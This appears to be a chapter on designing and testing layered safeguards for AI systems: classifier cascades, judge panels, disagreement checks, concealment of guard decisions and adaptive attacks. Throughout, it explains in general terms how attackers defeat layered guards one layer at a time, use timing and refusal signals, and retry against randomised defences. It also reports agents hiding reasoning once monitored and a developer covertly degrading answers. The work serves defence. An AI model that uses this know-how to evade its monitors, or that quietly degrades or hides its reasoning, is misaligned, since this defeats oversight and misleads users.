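Anthropic's guards against help with weapons of mass destruction are the best documented example of these choices. Anthropic calls them Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on examples generated from a constitution, as it later did for Fable's biology classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version. One classifier checked the user's input, and another checked the model's answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway. Either classifier could block on its own, so the pair worked as a veto.

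According to Anthropic, these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computation by 23.7% and raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues had invited 405 people to test an earlier prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a way to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak that answered all ten with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused far more harmless requests than the later version, so the test doesn't show that a guard with an acceptable refusal rate would be equally strong. Somebody found a universal jailbreak in a later public contest.

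One report during the first test looked like a success but exploited a fault outside the classifiers. The output classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but the surrounding software then sent up to 128 more tokens. A company that tests its guards should also test the software that carries out their decisions.

Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the system in three steps. They first replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the user's input and then monitors the answer in that context. Auto mode instead limits what its guard reads so that nobody can sway it. The difference makes sense because in a chat the user is the suspected attacker and can influence both sides of the exchange. Hiding one side from the guard wouldn't have removed that influence, and the guard would have lost the evidence that connects the two.

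The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the old pair, so Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of it that needed about a third as much computation as the large one. The small classifier passed on about a tenth of the traffic, so the cascade needs roughly 0.33 + 0.10, or 43%, of the computation that the large classifier would need to check everything. The first stage uses more than three quarters of that, so it was the obvious place to save more.

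In the final system, a probe replaces the small classifier. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate model. The probe screens all traffic and passes on about 5.5% of it. The exchange classifier then scores those cases, and the system bases its decision on a weighted sum of the two raw scores:

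z = 0.55·z(probe) + 0.45·z(classifier)

The probe therefore affects the outcome twice. The classifier reads an exchange only if the probe flags it as suspicious, and a confident flag can then get the exchange blocked even if the classifier leans slightly against blocking it.

| System | Computation (old pair = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Test queries | Weaknesses per million queries | Real traffic refused |
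|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

One attack exposed a serious weakness by getting answers detailed enough to be useful to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

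The cost clearly fell. It is much less certain that adding the probe made the system stronger, because testers found few weaknesses in either cascade. If the final system were no stronger than the one before it, testers would have found 1.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 queries, and the chance of finding one or none would have been almost 50%. Testers found eight weaknesses in 993,000 queries across the three newer systems, less than half the old rate. This is better evidence that the redesign as a whole helped, though the rates are only roughly comparable because testers faced different questions and rewards in different rounds.

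A determined attacker may still succeed even when the rate per query is low. Expert testers working outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for the version of the cascade without the probe, though this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

Most of the 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic reports can't be due to the exchange classifier, the cascade or the probe. Anthropic measures the drop from the original system's rate of 0.38% to the final system's 0.05%, but the original design refused only 0.073% in the newer comparison. The cascade without the probe refused even less than the final system, whose main advantage over it was using an eighth of the compute.

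Cunningham and colleagues also report that the probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with one small classifier let fewer attacks through than combining two classifiers. This is some of the best evidence so far that reading activations adds something to reading text. The correlation compares how the guards ranked all attacks, not which attacks each guard missed, so it does not yet measure failure correlation. The researchers also tuned each combination's weights on the same attacks they used to measure its success, which slightly inflates the results for every combination. Equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the classifier, so the inflation there is probably small.

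### Panels of language-model judges

A company without its own probe might instead ask several general-purpose language models whether a request is an attack. Singapore's government technology agency tried this for its public chatbots. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) collected 770 harmless requests, many chosen because they resembled attacks, and 159 attacks generated by an automated tester. Each model scored each request, and the system compared a weighted average of the scores with a threshold.

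Le and colleagues measured performance by F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of attacks caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. A perfect judge scores 1.

| Judges combined | Combinations tried | Better than the best smaller combination | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
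| One | 5 | | 0.880 |
| Two | 10 | 4 | 0.896 |
| Three | 10 | 2 | 0.901 |
| Four | 5 | 0 | 0.899 |

Some pairs of judges modestly outperformed the better judge in the pair. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained the most, 0.024, while the worst pair lost 0.028. Adding a third judge usually made the results worse, and adding a fourth always did. The weaker of two candidates was sometimes the better addition, apparently because it detected things that the existing judges missed.

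With only 159 attacks, changing one judgement moves F1 by about 0.003. The gains from a third judge therefore amount to one or two more requests judged correctly, and some of the losses from a fourth were no larger. The results show that the benefit of adding judges runs out quickly, but they are weaker evidence that a large panel makes detection worse. Le and colleagues attribute the losses to conflicting signals. Overfitting is another likely cause, since a larger panel has more weights to tune.

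F1 also doesn't show which kind of error a judge tends to make. At the standard threshold, GPT-5.1 missed 34 of the 159 attacks and raised three false alarms, while Gemini 3 Flash missed 13 and raised 37. Their F1 scores were close (0.871 and 0.854), but a company guarding irreversible transfers would want Gemini 3 Flash, while one guarding a public information desk would probably want GPT-5.1. The Singapore service went live with one judge, a light and fast Gemini model.

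More sophisticated voting does little to help a panel whose members make the same mistakes. Kohli's nine judges were right 72.0% of the time by majority vote and 72.2% when each vote was weighted by the judge's accuracy. Judges with the same individual error patterns but independent errors would have reached about 94% by majority vote. On that task, leaving out any one of six of the judges improved the panel. On two other tasks, the best single judge beat the whole panel, although a company would need labelled cases to identify that judge.

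### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement among guards provides information that a vote discards. Kohli's nine judges were right 91% of the time when they were unanimous, but the majority was right only 63% of the time when at least one judge dissented. A system can treat disagreement as a reason to check again before deciding which guard is right.

In this example, two of the mail assistant's guards each have a 10% miss rate and a 2% false-alarm rate, and their errors are independent. The assistant sends a file if both guards approve it, blocks it if both flag it, and refers it for a second look if they disagree.

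| | Both approve | They disagree | Both object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| Legitimate transfers | 96.04% | 3.92% | 0.04% |

If the second look is right nine times in ten, the company misses 2.8% of thefts and blocks 0.43% of legitimate transfers. If either of the same two guards could block a transfer on its own, the company would miss only 1% of thefts but block almost 4% of legitimate transfers. A stronger model could take the second look, or the assistant could ask the employee. The assistant could also hold the message for ten minutes and tell him, which causes little inconvenience and gives him time to notice a transfer he never asked for.

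Asking a single guard how sure it is can't fully replace cross-checking, because a model can be confidently wrong. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that most of eight models overestimated their own accuracy. The models also differed widely in when they handed a decision over, and some preferred to do so even when told that their predictions were more than 90% accurate. Replacing a guard's model could therefore change how many cases it refers, even if the policy stays the same.

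Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a cheap way to get a second opinion. A second model reads the first model's answer, and the system measures how surprised it is by the words. If p(t) is the probability that the second model gave to the answer's *t*-th token, and the answer has *T* tokens, the surprise is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(t))

The surprise score equals 1 if the second model gave every token of the first model's answer a probability of 1, and it rises as that probability falls. On a broad set of exam questions, a wrong answer got a higher surprise score than a right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty and 50% for guessing. On trivia questions with a supporting text, however, the first model's own uncertainty was often the better signal. The models were small, and none of the answers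 came from an attacker.

#### Errors that produce no disagreement

Disagreement can't expose a mistake that both guards make. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, define the coverage of a disagreement check as the share of the more accurate guard's misses that the other one exposes:

C = 1 − P(both miss) / min(p₁, p₂)

Coverage is the share of one guard's errors that a second guard catches. If two guards each miss 10% of cases, and both miss the same 4%, coverage is 60%. Gorbett and colleagues measured coverage for pairs drawn from 15 open models, using probes that judged whether statements were true. It averaged about 40%, so about 60% of the better probe's errors raised no disagreement. Pairing models from different families barely changed the number of false statements that both probes accepted.

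Adding judges produces more disagreement, which can help flag the majority's errors but also creates more work. By Kohli's figures, at least one judge dissented on about 251 of the 280 items that the majority got wrong (nine in ten), but also on 681 of all 1,000 items. Many of those items were chosen because people disagree about them, so an ordinary mailbox should produce fewer splits. Even so, a company that reviews every item with a dissent will soon be reviewing a large part of its traffic.

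A second reviewer also has to be good enough to find errors the first one missed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by one model. Two reviews by that model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The two models in the mixed pair both found 41% of the errors that at least one of them found. The mixed pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer, not because it is a different model, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. A lightweight model from another company did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

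Asking each guard the same question in opposite forms can still catch some shared errors. For instance, the company could ask whether an address belongs to the lawyer, and separately whether it belongs to somebody else. A guard that says yes to both must be wrong once, and the company can detect this without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues tried this with pairs of models on four datasets. On one of them, a collection of curated statements, less than 3% of what both models accepted was false. On the other three, the share was between 8% and 37%, and the contradictions alone proved that it was at least 2% to 11%. The rest of the errors were consistent. A guard that consistently mistakes the thief's address for the lawyer's will answer yes to the first question and no to the second, so its answers won't contradict each other.

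For this reason the company should also review a sample of the transfers that all its guards approved. Gorbett and colleagues found that a more accurate probe was the best tool for finding errors shared by two probes, better than a detector trained on the two probes' joint behaviour. A strong model that is too slow to check every transfer could review the sample overnight.

#### An attacker who makes the guards agree

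Researchers in image recognition tried disagreement checks almost a decade ago. One defence, feature squeezing, ran a classifier on a picture and on simplified copies of it, and raised an alarm if the results differed too much. Its inventors reported that it detected more than 99% of some attacks. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) then showed that attackers who knew how the defence worked could evade it by altering a picture slightly so that the classifier made the same mistake on every version.

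He and colleagues also defeated a group of specialised classifiers and a combination of three detectors that different teams had designed. Fooling all three detectors required changing the picture hardly more than fooling the strongest one alone. Some attacks made for one defence also worked on others, which may explain why combining them helped so little.

*ATHENA* (2020) later revisited the idea of combining weak defences, arguing that two or three are too few but that a large and varied collection can complement one another. He et al. had given the attacker complete knowledge of the system, whereas a stranger who writes to the mail assistant knows much less. Their result means that an attacker can also target agreement between guards, not that combined guards always fail. A detection rate measured on attacks designed without the check in mind is therefore little guide to how well the check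 will hold up.

### When a person gives the second look

Referring a disputed case to a person works only while the person is paying attention. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ cases is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where *C* is the number of cases he can handle before he starts to flag. He makes no mistakes up to that point, then loses two percentage points with each further case until he catches only one danger in five.

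Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions that a programming agent might take, many of them deliberately hard to judge. Past a certain point, referring more actions to the reviewer made the system less safe. With a capacity of 50, referring every action let through 39% of the dangerous ones, while the best referral rate, 72%, let through 22%. With a capacity of 25, referring every action let through 57%, while the best rate, 64%, let through 42%.

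This follows from the assumption that the simulated reviewer tires, and Turan presents it as a property of the model, not a finding about people. Real reviewers also make mistakes when they are fresh, as Turan acknowledges, so they would probably let more through than the simulated one. The simulation is most useful as a reminder that each needless question uses up attention the reviewer may need for a later one. An attacker can exploit this by causing many harmless referrals, so the company should treat a sudden rise in referrals as suspicious in itself.

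People may also disagree about what they should stop. Turan had three language models play reviewers with different attitudes to risk. Their verdicts agreed only moderately. The pragmatic reviewer rated 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one 45. Before the mail assistant starts referring cases, the company should tell employees which transfers to stop.

### Two hundred checks in one task

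A chatbot's guards judge one exchange at a time, but an agent may take hundreds of actions to finish a task, and a guard can stop any of them. If each check has a false-alarm rate *f* and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Anthropic reports that the action classifier in auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions. That rate is excellent for a single check, but over 200 checks there is a 55% chance (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰) that the guard wrongly stops the agent at least once.

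With three independent guards, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a veto rule would wrongly stop 91% of such runs, and a majority vote would wrongly stop about 1%. To wrongly stop fewer than 5% of runs with a single guard, the company would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.026% per action, roughly one in 4,000.

False alarms probably aren't independent within a task. A guard that wrongly flags one command will tend to flag similar ones, so the alarms will be concentrated in some tasks. Fewer than 55% of runs would then be affected, but those runs would be stopped repeatedly. Many of an agent's actions also need no check, since auto mode lets it read and search freely.

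*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guards on agents that perceive and act in physical surroundings, as a household robot does. In one set of tests, the agent completed 61.9% of safe tasks without a guard, 59.2% with a guard that had a false alarm rate of 2.7%, and 45.2% with a guard that had a rate of 26.8%. Giving the second guard a camera image as well lowered its false alarm rate to 18.1% and raised completion to 50.7%, but it also made it easier for attacks to get through. The slowest guard in the tests made safe tasks take about 20 times as long.

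The damage a flag does depends on what happens next, as it does for a single request. If every objection ends the task, giving several guards a veto is hardly practical for long tasks. If the agent gets the reason and can try a safer way, or if only the disputed step waits for an answer, the company can tolerate far more objections. It can also keep the veto for the few actions that matter most. For example, an assistant that reads 199 messages and sends one file needs the strictest rule only when it sends the file.

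### Cross-checking is not cross-validation

In statistics, cross-validation is a way of estimating how well a system will do on cases not used to build it. People sometimes use the term differently, saying that guards "cross-validate" each other when they mean that one guard checks another's verdict.

Le and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. They divided their 929 requests into five parts, chose the weights and the threshold on four, and measured F1 on the fifth. They repeated this until each part had served once as the test set, then averaged the five results. Without this precaution, a panel of four judges could have looked better than a panel of three just because it had more weights to adjust.

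The procedure works for a single guard as well as for a panel, and it doesn't compare one guard's verdicts with another's. Its estimate holds for new cases from the same source as the old ones. A company that uses it should keep all variants of an attack in the same part, because otherwise the guard is trained on one variant and tested on a near copy, which inflates its score.

A harder test leaves a whole data source out of training. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector for shared errors and tested it on held-out statements from the same dataset, where it ranked a shared error above a correct judgement 82% of the time. When they trained it on four datasets and tested it on a fifth, the figure dropped to about 65%. The equivalent for the mail assistant would be to train the guard without any planted instructions and then measure how many it catches.

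Even that test uses attacks written before the guard was finished. For example, a program generated the attacks in the Singapore data to get past chatbots, not the panel of judges. An adaptive attacker starts with the finished panel and searches for a request that all its members will approve. Testing on old data can't replace that search, however the data is split.

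## Hiding where and when a guard intervenes

An attacker looking for a request that will get past every guard learns something from the response to each attempt. A company can slow the attacker down by making those responses less informative. It can hide that a guard exists, where the guard acts, which guard flagged the request, and when the consequence follows.

If a monitor checks the mail assistant's tool calls, a thief has to make the transfer look innocent as well as the request. A thief who doesn't know about the monitor may not disguise the transfer, and the monitor may catch him on his first try. But blocking actions eventually reveals a guard, so only one that silently records can stay secret for long. An agent that knows about a monitor may also change its behavior, as the agents in OpenAI's tests did when they wrote less reasoning after learning of one.

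A guard's intervention point is where it acts, which may be the input, an internal activation, the output or a tool call. If an answer breaks off halfway, an attacker can infer that the question got through and that something in the answer triggered a guard. A refusal before the first word suggests that the question needs rewording.

Several guards may act at the same point. If the assistant reports that an address is missing from the company's records, a thief learns that he needs to change only the address in his plan.

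The timing of a penalty can also tell a user which request triggered it. If the company locks an account seconds after a suspicious request, the user knows the cause, but if it waits until the evening, he has to guess among everything he did that day. Only some consequences, such as a warning or an account review, can wait. The company has to block a transfer before the file leaves. Delay also lets an attacker keep trying while his account stays open.

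### Why the blocking layer should stay secret

Suppose a lock has three dials with ten digits each. A thief who learns only whether the lock has opened may need 1,000 tries. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, he needs at most 30.

Guards can leak information in the same way. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the chances that a random variation of an attack gets past each of three independent guards. If the attacker can see which guard stopped him, he can solve them one at a time, keeping what works, and needs on average about

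1/q₁ + 1/q₂ + 1/q₃

attempts. If he sees only that something stopped him, he needs

1/(q₁q₂q₃)

Suppose an attacker guessing at random has a 1 in 100 chance of getting past each of three guards. If the attacker can see which guard blocked each attempt, they can work on one guard at a time and need about 300 attempts on average. If they can't, they have to get past all three at once, which takes about a million. The difference will be smaller in practice because attackers don't guess at random and guards share weaknesses.

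McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found in *STACK* that an attacker can defeat layered safeguards one at a time, even when attacks not designed for layers fail completely. The researchers, most of them at the safety organisation FAR.AI, built a model with guards on its input and output. On a set of clearly dangerous requests, their attack succeeded 71% of the time when the attacker could tell which layer had blocked an attempt. A different attack, prepared on another system and used without that information, succeeded 33% of the time. The two attacks differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of secrecy alone, but the second result shows that hiding which layer blocked an attempt doesn't make a system safe.

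Their main advice to defenders is to make all refusals look alike, whether a classifier blocked the request or the model declined it. One way is to have the model write the refusal even when a classifier made the decision. When they wrote, Claude Opus 4's API showed which component had blocked a request, and an attacker could infer this for GPT-5 from indirect signs.

Response times can also reveal which guard blocked a request, because a request blocked by the first guard comes back sooner than one that reaches the last. McKenzie and colleagues recommend sending each request through every stage even after an early guard has flagged it. When any guard can block on its own, this adds little computation, because only blocked requests go through extra stages.

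In a cascade, the stronger guard checks only what the first guard flags, so a slow response shows that the first guard flagged the request. Running the stronger guard on every request would hide this, but in Anthropic's cascade of two text classifiers it would have roughly tripled the computation, from 43% to 133% of what the large classifier needs alone. A company could instead hold every reply until a fixed time has passed, though everyone would then have to wait. Adding a random delay is weaker, because an attacker can repeat a request and average the delays.

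McKenzie and colleagues also want developers to keep guard models away from attackers. Attackers can practise on a guard, or a close relative of it, if a developer releases its weights or lets the public query it separately as a moderation service. They therefore suggest training guards on private data or building them from a base model that only the developer has. In a shorter account of the work, *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) state the rule that production guards should be strictly separate from publicly available models. Buying a guard from a different company may not be enough, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

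The percentages probably won't apply to commercial systems. The guards were small open models, though the researchers let them refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than a product could. The researchers also found weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking one component at a time, so the problem isn't limited to their own test system. It is less certain how much each recommendation helps, because the comparison of 71% with 33% comes closest to testing any of them.

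### Kerckhoffs's principle

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century writer on military ciphers, held that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about its design. Only the key, which the users can change, has to be secret. Cryptographers still follow this principle and distrust "security by obscurity".

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) applies the principle to AI. It grants that hiding how a system works can help protect it, and it doesn't call for publishing every detail. But it argues that relying on secrecy as the main protection is risky and can give the defender a false sense of security.

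The principle matters because a key is much easier to replace than a design. If a thief learns an employee's password, the company can change it in a minute. If he learns that the monitor of tool calls never checks calendar invitations, the company has to change the monitor, and it may not know that he has found out. Such facts spread when staff change jobs or suppliers sell the same product to many customers, and a stranger can discover them by buying a copy and experimenting. Trained guards are especially hard to fix because their weak spots are part of what they have learned and can't be swapped out like a password.

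Even a perfectly uniform refusal tells the attacker that his attempt failed. Information theory gives a measure of how much he learns. If an attempt has a probability *q* of getting through, the answer carries on average

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits. An attacker whose attempts work one time in a million learns about 0.00002 bits from each, because he expected the refusal. One whose attempts already work half the time learns a full bit. Uniform refusals therefore do most to hinder an attacker who starts far from success. They do much less against one who has practised on a similar system and needs only small corrections, and some attacks need nothing more than the decision to block.

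A company can check whether it relies too much on secrecy by giving its testers a full description of the guards. If the guards still stop nearly as many attacks as before, secrecy is a useful extra. If most attacks now succeed, the protection depended on secrecy and will last only until the details leak.

### Guards that change

A defender can assume that attackers will learn the design and make some of its details unpredictable. A randomised defence makes a new random choice for each request, such as which guard checks it. A moving defence changes its configuration over time, for example by replacing its models after a certain number of queries. Both can follow Kerckhoffs's principle, because the design can be public as long as nobody can predict the current choice.

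*To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) proposed randomising how an agent's prompt is assembled. Developers often place markers around outside text so the model can distinguish that text from its instructions. An attacker who knows the markers can try to imitate them, so this defence picks a pair at random for each request. It has only 84 pairs to choose from, all public, and a pair leaked in one answer remains valid in later requests.

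In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) replaced the fixed collection with a new pair of markers for every request, computed from the time, a session number and a random number. Each marker has 24 hexadecimal digits, so there are 2⁹⁶ possibilities. On a Llama model, one kind of attack succeeded in 38 of 100 attempts, down from 88 with the fixed collection. On a DeepSeek model, the same attack fell from 45 to 38, a difference that could easily be chance.

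These figures are weak evidence about unpredictability, because the attack texts were fixed in advance and made no use of leaked markers. The new markers may have worked better on Llama because of how they look. The evidence on leaks is more relevant. One attack got the model to reveal its markers in 47% of attempts with the fixed collection and in none with the new design. Another made it reveal them every time under both, but a pair leaked under the new design is useless in the next request. Somebody who can read the system's logs could still reconstruct a pair, so Dorzhiev and Liu recommend adding a secret key to the calculation.

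Randomness has the drawback of helping attackers who can try again. If a guard gives random verdicts and misses a particular attack 5% of the time, it has a 64% chance of missing it at least once in 20 identical attempts, and a 92% chance in 50. Repeating the attack gains nothing if the guard always gives the same verdict on the same input. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call the advantage of retrying the nag factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in.

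Lucas and colleagues also fixed the random choices in three randomised defences for image classifiers, which made the defences predictable. Two were about as robust as before. The third classified 67% of images correctly under attack, compared with 88% for the random original, but it caught up when it alternated among three fixed patterns. Most of the protection had come from parts of the defences other than the randomness. They accept that randomness helps against some attackers who learn by querying a system. Their main results concern attackers who know the defence in full, whereas a stranger writing to the mail assistant does not have that knowledge.

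A company could keep some of the benefit by picking a guard at random for each sender and using that guard for a week. A stranger who sent the same message 50 times that week would then have it checked by the same guard each time. He could send it from 50 addresses instead, but the company could look for near-identical messages from different senders.

Moving defences have a mixed record. Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, found that attackers with very little information could evade several of them and learn something about how they worked from their verdicts alone. Attackers succeed partly because classifiers share weaknesses, so an input that fools one often fools its replacement.

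Correlated failures therefore matter as much for random rotation as for a veto. If three guards each miss 10% of thefts, including 4% that all three miss, letting any guard veto a transfer reduces the misses to 4%. Picking one guard at random for each transfer misses 10% on average, including the 4% that no guard catches. Rotation makes sense when running all the guards would cost too much, or when the company retrains them often enough that an attack that worked before may no longer work.

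### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic tried a stronger form of concealment, in which users couldn't tell whether a safeguard had acted on their request. For requests about developing frontier language models, Fable itself answered, but Anthropic made the answer less effective without telling the user. Fable's cybersecurity and biology classifiers, by contrast, triggered a notice.

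Anthropic disclosed this in the 319-page system card, the safety document it published with the model on June 9. Willison (2026) reproduces the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The safeguards targeted work such as building the systems that train large models or designing chips for them. Anthropic listed three methods: changing the user's prompt, fine-tuning a small number of the model's parameters, and using steering vectors, which push the model's activations in a chosen direction. It estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, and expected them to have "minimal behavioral impact" beyond limiting help with frontier models.

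Anthropic said it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the people it worried about most were the least likely to obey. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that Anthropic also cited national security, saying it did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries catch up in chips and the software that runs them.

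Researchers and developers protested within hours, and the next day Anthropic reversed the policy but kept the restriction itself. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Claude Opus 4.8, as they did for cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), software that calls the model directly gets a refusal that gives the category of the reason, unless the developer has set up another model to take over.

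#### Anthropic's reason for hiding them

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding a safeguard. The company said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that getting this right takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which let it release the model quickly with very few false alarms. Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

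The reasoning about attackers is sound. If the guard shows a notice when it intervenes, an attacker can try different wordings until one triggers no notice, so the developer needs a wide safety margin to catch the wordings he would find this way. Without a notice, he may never realise he should change his wording, and the guard can leave more borderline requests alone. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic warned users they might see more false alarms while it refined the new classifiers, so the company evidently expected the change to have a drawback.

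But hidden safeguards may not have fooled the intended targets for long. A well-funded laboratory measures its results and can compare Fable's work with another model's, while a student with one project and nothing to compare it with is much less likely to notice a problem.

#### What the critics objected to

Users cannot detect false alarms from a hidden safeguard. A biologist who sees that a harmless question has gone to a weaker model can complain and rephrase it. If a hidden safeguard had weakened Fable's answer instead, the biologist would not have known to complain, and Anthropic would have lost the reports that help a developer find its classifier's mistakes. Outsiders also had no way to check the 0.03% figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*, noticed many confident claims online that the true rate must be much higher.

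An altered answer can also do more damage than a refusal. Suppose a researcher asks for code to test a new training method, and a safeguard mistakes her for a competitor and makes the code slightly worse. The method performs badly, and she drops it or publishes the result. A refusal would have delayed her by an hour. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies". Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field. He also asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it did elsewhere.

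Interfering with a model while it runs may also have unplanned effects. Early prototypes of the safeguards made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, according to the revised system card. Anthropic saw signs of apparent distress in the model as a result, but the safeguards it launched did not increase those signs.

Far more users lost trust than were directly affected by the hidden safeguards, which would have changed about 0.03% of answers, or 300 in a million. If ordinary mistakes spoil another 20,000, a user who gets a bad answer can't tell whether the safeguards caused it, and may suspect sabotage every time. Mowshowitz argues that having users worry about 3% of their queries would be far worse than having a visible safeguard act on 0.3%. He accepts that a visible block lets attackers test their wording, but he still thinks Anthropic should have known that the hidden version was unacceptable.

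The policy also raised suspicion about the company's motives. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. After the reversal, Lambert acknowledged that Anthropic had addressed a key concern, but he didn't think it had fully restored trust.

Some critics objected to the restriction itself, so making the safeguards visible doesn't address their objections. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, complained that Anthropic could keep using its best model for frontier research while denying that use to others. Willison wanted the company to drop this category of refusals.

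Mowshowitz also partly defends hidden safeguards. He notes that hidden limits are nothing new, because every developer trains its models to avoid certain answers, often in ways that users can't see. But such training generally applies to everyone who uses the model, and outside testers can measure its effects. A safeguard that acts on 0.03% of requests may never show up in a public test, and two people who use the same model can get answers of different quality without knowing it.

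### What to hide, and from whom

The arguments for and against concealment mostly concern different facts. McKenzie and colleagues want to hide which layer intervened and how long it took, and an honest user loses little without these diagnostic details. Fable's critics objected to hiding that an answer had changed, which an honest user needs to know before relying on it. The company can therefore give different people around the mail assistant different information.

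| Fact | Employee | Stranger who sends mail | Company's reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards check the assistant's work | Told in general terms | Not told | Told |
| A guard stopped or changed something | Told every time | Not told | Told |
| The general reason | Told | Not told | Told |
| Which guard objected, and its score | Not told | Not told | Told |
| An account review has begun | Told once the company has looked into it | Not applicable | Told |

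A dishonest employee also learns from the second row that his attempt failed. The guards have to work even when he knows this, with limits on how often he can try. The general reason reveals a little more, as the category in Fable's refusals does, but without it an honest employee wouldn't know whether to correct an address or ask for permission. The notice can include a reference number, so that a reviewer can look up the details and correct a false alarm without explaining how the guard works to the person who triggered it.

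The agent also needs some explanation when a guard blocks an action, as in Claude Code. But if a stranger's email has hijacked the mail assistant, it might repeat that explanation in its reply to the stranger. The company should keep the agent's explanation as general as the one it gives the employee, and have a guard check that outgoing mail doesn't contain it.

A guard that finds a confidential page in the supplier's contract could stop the transfer, or remove the page and notify the employee. If it removed the page without notifying him, he would believe the lawyer had reviewed the whole contract.

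## Testing guards against an attacker who adapts

The simplest way to test the mail assistant's guards is to run a stored collection of attacks through them and count the misses. The test takes little effort, and anybody can repeat it. The company learns much less from a good result than from a bad one, which shows that the guards need work, because a real attacker can use attacks that aren't in the collection.

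Testing the guards on the collection measures how often they miss its attacks on average. An adaptive attacker searches for the attack they are most likely to miss. How close he gets depends on what he knows about the guards and how long he can search.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the inventors had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues blame the original tests, which used fixed sets of known attacks or general-purpose attack programs with little computing power. Four of the 12 defences were separate classifiers, so the result applies directly to guards. The researchers still think such classifiers are worth having because they stop some careless or opportunistic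 attackers.

### Ten guard models on new prompts

A guard can do badly on new attacks even if nobody has adapted those attacks to it. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available guard models on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. The scores below are the percentages of prompts that each of five of the models judged correctly.

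| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 |
| WildGuard-7B (Allen AI) | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B (IBM) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B (Meta) | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B (IBM) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 |

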